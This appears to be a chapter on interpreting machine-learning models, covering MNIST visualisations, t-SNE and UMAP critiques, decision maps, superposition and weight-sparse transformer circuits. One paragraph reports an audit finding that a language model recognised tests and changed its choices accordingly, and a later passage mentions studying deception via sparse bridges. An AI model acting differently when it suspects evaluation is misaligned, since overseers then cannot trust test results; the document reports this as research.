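Testing a model on patients' outcomes, as the Michigan researchers did, doesn't show how it works. When a model has too many inputs to draw in full, people can still make a flat picture of it, though the picture may not be faithful. Handwritten digits are a good test of this approach. MNIST, a standard collection of them, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. A model that sorts the digits into the classes 0 to 9 therefore has 784 inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel, and nobody could draw its answers for every combination.

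### Slices and averages

The simplest picture is a slice, a heat map made by varying two pixels in one image of a 3 and keeping the other 782 fixed. Each square shows the model's actual output for one image. But the heat map covers only images that match the chosen 3 in all 782 other pixels, which excludes a 3 in anyone else's handwriting. There are also 306,936 pairs of pixels, so viewing every heat map for this one image, at a minute each, would take 213 days without a break.

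Most of those heat maps would probably be a single colour, since two pixels seldom decide what a digit is. A more useful slice passes through three whole images. If A is a 3, B an 8 and C a 5, then

image = A + s × (B − A) + t × (C − A)

gives A when s and t are both 0, B when s is 1 and t is 0, and C when s is 0 and t is 1. Other values give blends of the three. A map of s against t shows exactly where the model's answer changes from 3 to 8. It is still one plane out of infinitely many, and most of the blends look like double exposures that nobody would write.

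A partial dependence plot uses many images instead of one. It shows the model's average answer, such as its average probability for the digit 8, when one pixel is set to the same brightness in every image. Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt the predictions of black boxes from averaged curves of this kind.

A pixel can matter and still have a flat curve, as each switch did in the lamp example, because averaging discards the differences between images. Suppose a pixel lies where a 3 is open and an 8 has a loop. In images of 3s, brightening the pixel might raise the predicted probability of an 8, because it begins to close the gap. In images of 8s whose loop surrounds the pixel, brightening it might lower that probability by the same amount. If the two kinds of image are equally common, the two effects cancel in the average. Plotting two pixels together would still average over the other 782.

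The plot can also depend on images that do not occur. To draw the curve for a corner pixel, the computer sets that pixel to white in every image, although handwritten digits rarely reach the corner. The plot gives the model's predictions for these images as much weight as any others.

### Projections

A projection turns each image into a dot on a plane. If the projection is linear, both coordinates of the dot are weighted sums of the pixels:

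horizontal = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u₇₈₄x₇₈₄

vertical = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₈₄x₇₈₄

Each point on the plane fixes only these two sums, so it represents a set of images with 784 − 2 = 782 dimensions. Suppose the horizontal coordinate is the total brightness of the top half of the image and the vertical coordinate is that of the bottom half. Moving ink around within either half doesn't move the point, so a neat 3 can share a point with a scatter of specks. The classifier may well label the two images differently, and then no single colour would be right for that point.

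Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights so that the dots keep as much of the variation in the data as any linear projection can. The share kept depends on the data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports examples in which the first two components held about 49% of the variation in measurements of brain cells (after some preprocessing), 6.6% in a collection of encyclopaedia paragraphs and 5.8% in human genomes.

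One response is to look at the model from several angles. In *Visualizing statistical models*, Wickham, Cook and Hofmann recommend a "grand tour", an animation that rotates smoothly through randomly chosen flat views. They used it on a model of 178 wines made from three varieties of grape. The model's regions around the average wine of each variety looked close together in a few views and clearly apart in most. Offert likewise suggests replacing single pictures of a network's internal state with many. This guards against a misleading view, but there are far more views to look through with 784 pixels than with a handful of chemical measurements.

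The most popular projections for finding groups in data, t-SNE and UMAP, are not linear. They try to keep neighbours together and give up on preserving longer distances. In outline, t-SNE works like this:

1. For each image, the computer gives every other image a neighbour score that falls quickly with distance. It scales the scores so that they add up to 1.
2. It places a dot on the plane for every image and works out similar scores from the positions of the dots.
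3. It moves the dots little by little to bring the two sets of scores as close together as it can.

UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes its clusters tighter.

A wide gap between two clusters in a t-SNE plot doesn't reliably show that the groups are very different, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. The score in step 1 is proportional to e^(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between two images and σ sets how quickly the score falls. Adding the same number to every squared distance multiplies all of an image's scores by the same factor, which the scaling then cancels out. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that images in different clusters are three times as far apart as images in the same cluster. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109, so images in different clusters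 are only 4% further apart, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot from both datasets.

Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot looked almost identical to the original's. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. A person checking a classifier would especially want to notice an image unlike any other in the collection, but t-SNE may place it inside an ordinary cluster.

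These distortions have also caused trouble in genomics. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes the criticism that a project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers received for publishing a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The plot's neat clusters were an artefact of the method. De Bodt and colleagues note that UMAP and t-SNE may put a child of parents from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two.

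### The elephant and its critics

Biologists routinely use these plots to sort cells by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured how well the plots preserve each cell's neighbours. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and the 30 nearest in the plot. On average, more than 70% of the cells on either list were on only one of them, so the lists shared fewer than 14 of their 30 cells.

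They also looked at groups of cells that were all about equally far from one another. Within such groups, the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest was 4 to 200 times as large in the plots as it was before plotting. Some such distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart. According to a bound that Chari and Pachter cite, keeping every distance among 10,000 cells correct to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

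To show that the shape of a plot may mean little, they wrote a program that arranges cells in the outline of an elephant. On their two measures of how well a plot preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant plot scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

Chari and Pachter also found that in plots of a standard machine-learning dataset of digits, clusters that seemed to hold one digit had others mixed in. Classifiers can tell the digits apart accurately in higher dimensions, so someone who judged a classifier by such a plot might wrongly expect it to confuse them.

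Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but argued that both measures tested only distances, whereas biologists often want to see groups. They checked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot were of the same type. The figure was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for the elephant and PCA. Fewer than 40% of the neighbours in any plot were also the cell's nearest neighbours in the original data, but in t-SNE and UMAP the others were usually still close to it there.

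This is a good answer to the elephant, but it doesn't refute the measurements of distance, and Lause and colleagues agree that nobody should trust the plots blindly or base further calculations on them. The two sides disagree about using the plots to explore data. Chari and Pachter think the plots do more harm than good even there, because a user can't tell which features are real without already knowing the data. De Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 researchers that includes Kobak, compare the plots to microscopes and list things that they or others have found using the plots, such as mislabelled samples, duplicates and a cluster of retracted papers.

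The defenders have the better case when the goal is to find faults, as long as somebody investigates anything strange in the plot. Checking a strange cluster takes little work, and the original images will show whether it is real. But a plot that looks normal is poor evidence that the model has no faults.

### Decision maps

A t-SNE plot of digits has a more basic limitation for anyone checking a classifier, which is that it shows the images and not the model. Wang and Telea, in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, distinguish pictures of sets, such as a collection of digits, from pictures of functions. A decision map is a picture of a function. To make one, a computer

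1. projects the known images onto a plane, for example with UMAP;
2. trains an inverse projection, a second program that turns any position on the plane back into an image of 784 pixels;
3. applies the inverse projection at every point of a fine grid, including the empty areas between the dots;
4. runs the classifier on each generated image and colours the point by the predicted digit.

The result looks like a political map with ten countries, and it seems complete because every point has a colour. But the inverse projection generates only one image per point, or 250,000 images for a grid of 500 by 500 points, and neighbouring points usually get similar images. All 250,000 may therefore lie on something like a crumpled two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions.

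In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2025), Wang and Telea tested this on all six inverse projections they knew of. For each data point and its 120 nearest neighbours, they counted the independent directions that each accounted for at least 1% of the variation. They then projected the data onto the plane and back, and counted again. The table gives the averages for three of the methods.

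| | Artificial data | Smartphone motion data | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variables | 10 | 561 | 784 |
| Directions in the original data | 10.0 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| After a round trip with DBM | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| After a round trip with SDBM | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| After a round trip with DeepView | 5.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 |

The digits vary locally in only about 20 directions, and projecting them to two dimensions and back loses most of those. On the maps, the number of local directions was 2 almost everywhere for DBM and SDBM, and about 2 for DeepView except close to the dots. Two other methods reproduce the known images perfectly by design, but their count also fell to about 2 between those images. Another method, iMDS, kept a high count only by adding random noise, and the digits it generated were unrecognisable.

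The borders on a decision map are therefore only the places where the sheet cuts through the classifier's real boundaries. To see how this affects a viewer's impression, Wang and Telea trained six classifiers to tell two species of iris apart using three measurements, so that they could draw the real boundaries in three dimensions. A decision tree assigned one species to two separate regions. In the first study, one of three maps showed both regions. The second study used a different projection for that map, and none of its six maps showed both regions.

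Maps can also make a model look more complicated than it is. The real boundary of logistic regression is a flat plane, but two of the methods drew it as a jagged border, which would make a viewer think the model was erratic. The maps in the first study did capture the general character of the classifiers, showing smoother borders for those whose real boundaries were smooth.

Researchers are still working on the method. *ShapDBM* (2026) projects Shapley values, the credits that SHAP assigns to the inputs, instead of the inputs themselves, and produces maps of similar or higher quality on three datasets. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the sheet by picking a place on the map and an image of interest, then pulling the sheet towards that image with a slider. The paper demonstrates this by making a photograph of a frowning dog smile. A person checking a classifier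 could use it to look at many more surfaces, though each map would still show only one.

### Simplified copies that fail on new inputs

Researchers who study language models often reduce a network's internal values to a few dimensions, plot them, and use the plot to infer how the network does its task. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a reduction keeps the information the network needs, by putting the reduced values back into the network and comparing its answers with the original network's.

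They simplified the attention mechanism, the part that determines which earlier symbols the network uses at each step. The mechanism compares a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a list for each earlier position, called a key. One simplification kept only the few directions in which keys and queries varied most, much as PCA does. Another sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. A third left the keys and queries unchanged but made the network attend only to the best match.

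The first task was to close nested brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. When plotted along two directions, the keys and queries lined up by nesting depth, and the network seemed to use much the same method as a human-written algorithm for the task. A copy simplified to four dimensions gave the same answer as the original almost 100% of the time on arrangements of brackets that had occurred in training. The original was still nearly perfect on new arrangements, but the copy's answers differed considerably from the original's. A copy with eight dimensions did badly on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled well.

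Attending only to the best match caused the opposite error. That copy agreed closely with the original network except on deeper nesting, where the copy was slightly more accurate, so anyone who studied it would have expected the original to handle deep nesting better than it did.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel) at a time and counted only characters that the original network had predicted correctly. The simplified networks generally matched the original better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The worst case was a head that apparently helps to copy words from earlier in the code. When they kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, the simplified network matched the original on 75% of repeated words in Java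 and on as few as 61% in one of the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, so not every new kind of input causes the problem.

This is probably because these methods rank directions by how much the values vary along them, which may not match how much the answer depends on them. In the bracket network, the main directions captured coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which were enough for familiar sequences but not for harder ones. The networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying several parts together could make a network behave less like the original.

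The same thing could happen with a digit classifier. A projection fitted to ordinary handwriting might leave out the directions that matter for smudged or unusual digits, which are the inputs a checker has most reason to worry about.

### A small model or a small picture

The chart of the two-variable reoffending model looks similar to a decision map, with dots on a plane and a border between two predictions. Everyone at the same point on the chart has the same age and number of convictions and gets the same prediction, so the colours are exact for every possible defendant. Shape functions are also exact, because an additive model computes its predictions by adding them up. A point on a decision map, however, shows the classifier's answer for one generated image, and other images that belong at the same point may get a different answer.

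Slices and decision maps can therefore prove that a fault exists but cannot rule one out. If a point among the 3s has the colour for 8, and the image generated from that point is plainly a 3 to a human viewer, the classifier is wrong. If there is no such point, the classifier may still have faults off the surface. An odd feature in a partial dependence curve or a t-SNE plot is weaker evidence of a fault, because the averaging or the placement of the dots may have caused it.

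Some models can be drawn exactly, without a projection. The digit classifier in Wang and Telea's maps was a logistic regression, which scores each digit by adding up 784 weighted pixels and a constant. Anyone with the parameters could draw each digit's weights as a 28 by 28 image, bright where ink raises the score and dark where it lowers it. Ten such images and ten constants would contain the entire model, although a person might still struggle to find the model's faults by looking at them.

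A developer could also make the classifier low-dimensional by giving it only the first two principal components of each image. A flat chart would then show its answer for every possible pair of values. The classifier would probably be much less accurate, judging by the cells, where neighbours in a two-component plot were of the same type less than 62% of the time. The chart would also leave out the step from 784 pixels to two numbers. A neat 3 and a scatter of specks with the same two values would get the same answer, and nobody could tell from the chart.

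## Sparse language models: readability from fewer connections, not fewer dimensions

A person can draw a simple digit classifier as ten images of its weights, but no set of pictures could cover everything a language model does. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Even a small experimental model may read 256 tokens at a time. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, that allows 1,000^256, or 10^768, possible inputs. Tokens also have no natural order, so a curve plotted with tokens such as "cat" and "import" along its axis would have no meaningful shape.

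That leaves Olah's alternative of reading the parameters like a program's code. The parameters are the instructions, and the values that neurons pass on are the variables. Just as a programmer can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, a person can't understand a weight that connects two neurons without knowing what each neuron responds to. Olah therefore thinks the central task is to break a network's internal values into pieces that people can understand separately, and expects this to be at least as hard as working out a large, complicated program.

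Hospitals could test the sepsis model when they could not inspect it, but a language model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made.

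### Five concepts in two dimensions

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes the program hard to read. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how this can happen. One of them receives the strengths of five invented concepts, each from 0 to 1. It must squeeze them into two internal values and then recover all five:

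h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the five strengths, h the two internal values and x′ the recovered strengths. The ten weights in W give each concept a direction on a plane. Wᵀ contains the same ten weights, so the network recovers a concept's strength by measuring how far h lies in that concept's direction. The constants in b are usually negative here, so they remove small amounts of noise. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero.

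If all the concepts are usually present, the trained network keeps the two most important ones, gives them perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each concept is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it keeps all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The table gives weights for such a pentagon, calculated so that the network recovers any single concept perfectly when it is at full strength.

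| Concept present | First internal value | Second internal value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| C | −0.97 | 0.71 |
| D | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| E | 0.37 | −1.14 |

Suppose only A is present. Measuring h along the five directions gives 1.45 for A, 0.45 for its neighbours B and E, and −1.17 for C and D. With b at −0.45, A comes out as 1 and the others as 0, which is correct. If A and C are both present, they largely cancel each other, and both point partly towards B. The network then wrongly outputs a little under 0.5 for B and 0 for both A and C.

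This error is tolerable because it is rare. If each of the five concepts is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present at once only 8% of the time. The network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. By their measure, each concept in the pentagon gets two-fifths of a dimension.

Reducing the number of internal dimensions makes the network's state easier to draw but its program harder to read. With two units, the state can be drawn as a dot on a page with five labelled arrows, but a value of 0.37 in the first unit could mean B, E, or A at about a third of its strength. With five units, the network could give each concept its own unit. A reader could then label every unit with one word, even though nobody can draw five dimensions.

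Larger networks have far more room for superposition because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks roughly imitate much larger, sparsely connected networks in which each concept has its own neuron. But they used synthetic data, and they say it is very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

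Discouraging superposition in one place may only move it elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, describes an earlier design in which strongly active neurons suppressed weaker ones. More neurons each came to represent a single concept, but the network packed other concepts into the suppressed neurons, which a later step could amplify again.

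### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, restricting the connections throughout each network. The models are transformers, the usual design for language models, in which attention layers move information between tokens and layers of neurons process each token separately. All the layers read from and write to a shared set of values called channels.

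In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every neuron has a connection to every channel. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections during training:

1. The training program adjusts the weights as usual.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps a fixed share of them, choosing the largest, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It repeats this after every adjustment and gradually lowers the share it keeps, usually over the first half of training.

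In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot spread a concept across many channels, and a reader has few connections to trace from it.

Most of these models have 2,048 channels, so they do not have fewer dimensions. The researchers set the number of nonzero weights separately from the width, so they could widen a model without adding nonzero weights. A wider model has more places to store concepts, so fewer concepts need to be mixed together.

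To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a second program looks for the smallest part of the network that can still do the task, called a circuit. It learns an on-off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a value inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. The program minimises the sum of the model's prediction error on the task and a penalty for each node left on.

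The usual target was a loss of 0.15. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. The researchers then counted the edges, or nonzero weights, between the remaining nodes, and a smaller count means a more readable model.

Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the full network uses those nodes. Circuit size is only a proxy for readability, because a person might not understand even a small circuit. The researchers therefore read three circuits by hand, which took about a day each.

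### How one circuit closes a string

The simplest of the three closes strings. In code such as `print("hello")`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token. To close the string, the model must detect that token and classify its quotation mark as single or double.

In the first layer of neurons, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, single or double, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

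An attention head in a later layer then matches the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies a value from the best matches, as in the bracket-closing network. Here the key comes from the neuron that detects opening marks, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes their types. The query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where it raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

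As an invented example, suppose the query is 5, the opening mark has a key of 1, and nine other tokens have keys of 0. Attention is proportional to e raised to the power of query times key, which is about 148 for the opening mark and 1 for each other token, so the opening mark gets 148/157, or 94%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94, and the model uses the sign to determine which mark closes the string.

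The published diagram shows the whole circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. A reader can follow every step, as in the heating formula, but only for this task. The two neurons and the attention head's key and value channels have 41 edges, and the 32 outside the circuit may matter for other tasks. Gao and colleagues also found that only some nodes in the circuit have the same meaning throughout the training text.

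### Faults that a reader could predict

A circuit for counting brackets gives better evidence that reading a circuit can reveal faults. Python lists begin and end with square brackets, and when a list and the list inside it end together, they need two closing brackets. The model therefore has to track how deeply the lists are nested.

Gao and colleagues found that one attention head detects opening brackets and calculates their average frequency in the text so far. A second head checks whether that average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If it is, the model predicts two closing brackets.

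An example with invented numbers shows the fault in this method. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens scores 0.1, and a nested list with two scores 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. But a nested list of 40 tokens with two opening brackets scores only 0.05, so the model classifies it as simple. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment could cause the opposite error by raising a simple list's score to 0.2.

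Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit, and both occurred. The full network, not just the pruned circuit, failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Reading a sparse model had therefore revealed a weakness in dense ones. Caruana knew about the asthma problem before seeing it in a graph, whereas Gao and colleagues worked out how the model would fail and then confirmed it.

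The task made this easier because Python's rules determine the correct number of brackets. The German doctors had no such rule when they disagreed about which risk curves to keep. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits for looking simple and read them themselves. They did not test whether other people would find the same faults.

Even the bracket circuit is hard to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns the variable a value, and later uses the name to find that place again. The researchers could follow this procedure but describe the circuit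 as only partly untangled.

### The price of fewer connections

In the heart disease survey, a readable model was almost as accurate as the best black box. But according to Gao and colleagues, a readable, sparse language model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. One of the researchers wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method "comes at a terrible cost".

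Gao and colleagues plotted each model's error in predicting code against the average size of its circuits. For models of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. The best combinations form a frontier, where improving either circuit size or prediction makes the other worse.

Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller. The wider model has more possible places for connections, and each neuron has fewer connections on average. Longer training also improves predictions, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

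Nobody has shown how far widening can go. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a limit in November 2026, along with training cost and instability. In 2022 Olah wrote that the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many.

Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to look for circuits that recur in larger models. They do not expect to train a leading model this way. They accept that circuits for complicated behaviour would be extremely large, so people might need other AI systems to help read them. More capable models may also do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

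### When the circuit differs from the model

A reader who checks a circuit is checking the network after a program has switched off almost everything else. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested whether such a circuit works the same way as the full model. Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three language tasks. For two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. For the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was less.

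Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a circuit for a task the model never learned.

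Circuits for sensible tasks could also be misleading. In one full model, an attention head focused on the character's name to choose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, and the circuit worked only because the head copied large values for names and tiny values for other words. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model.

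The most worrying result is that many pruned circuits failed on new inputs that the full model usually got right. Drori pruned the model using sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the last word must match the gender of the first person. The two people in these sentences always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model must have been using something like the correct rule, matching the first name, since it was right for 81% of sentences in which both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of those 77 circuits used only the wrong rule and failed on almost every same-gender sentence.

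The simplified attention heads studied by Friedman and colleagues had a similar weakness. They matched the original network on familiar inputs but not always on new ones. A person reading one of Drori's faulty circuits would report an error that the full model does not make, and a faulty circuit could also hide a real error.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also departed from the original work by setting unused nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, in which an opposing program tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which unused nodes to switch off. This would expose circuits that work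 only because the missing parts happen to cancel out.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their check is imperfect. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because the full model failed on long lists, as predicted from the circuit. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. The unexplained part would matter most to someone looking for rare faults.

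### Explaining one weight at a time

Reading individual weights avoids the pruning problem, since nothing else in the network has to be switched off. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many nonzero weights have a short explanation that holds across all kinds of text the model was trained on. Their method has four steps:

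1. A program sets one weight to zero and records where in a body of text the model's predictions change.
2. A large language model reads the places with the biggest changes and writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. The program restores the weight only where a rule applies and measures how much of the damage this repairs. It then restores the weight only where the rule does not apply.
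4. It keeps the best rule and tests it on new text.

The measure of repair is

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.341, recovery is 1 − 0.001 / 0.010, or 0.9. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies gives a recovery of at least 0.75 and restoring it elsewhere gives at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would give full recovery without explaining what the weight does.

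The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules reliably passed on average across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
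| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

By the strictest measure, weights in Drori's sparse model were about six times as likely to have an explanation as weights in the dense model of the same design. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. The program scores each rule by its effect on predictions, so the scores do not rely on the language model's own judgment.

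Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable explanation. Some may need a more complicated rule. Nearly all the rules depended on one token or its close neighbours, and none could express a condition such as "inside an open string", the kind of fact the string-closing circuit needs.

A rule also describes only when a weight matters. A reader who knows that a weight affects predictions after *import* would not know whether it makes them better or worse, or how it works with other weights. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules for numbers of different lengths. A reader would have to combine the nine rules to understand the neuron, much as readers of the bicycle model had to combine several graphs to learn the effect of the hour.

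### Bridges to existing models

Because sparse models take so much compute, people will mostly need to check dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's and back.

The training program also runs hybrids of the two models, because the models might use the values differently even if the bridges translate them accurately. Each hybrid starts a prediction in one model, crosses a bridge at some layer and finishes in the other. The program then adjusts the sparse model and the bridges until the hybrids' predictions are close to those of the original dense model.

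The researchers tested the bridges by changing one value in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. In a task about closing strings, they gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark, then set the sparse model's value for quote type to what it would have been for a single mark. After translation, this change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

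A second test used the line `return True`, which should end with a new line, but `while True` should end with a colon. The researchers changed a value that indicates whether a line needs a colon. The dense model became more likely to add one, but the effect was weaker.

These results show that a concept identified in a sparse model can correspond to something that affects a dense model's output, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers chose both values by hand, and the dense model had only four layers. Gao and colleagues have not yet used bridges on a large model, but they suggest doing so for a narrow but important part of its behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, because this would take less work than explaining the whole model.

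A more established approach trains a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a dense model's internal values using a large set of concepts, only a few of which are active at once. This can untangle superposition without retraining the dense model. But Gao and colleagues object that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the concepts the autoencoder happened to learn, and they cite one study whose circuits had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

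Even that extra network may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a dense model's own neurons can describe its computations as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does, and they built a method for tracing circuits through those neurons. If the method works for a wide range of tasks, people could trace circuits in the models they already use without first training a sparse copy.
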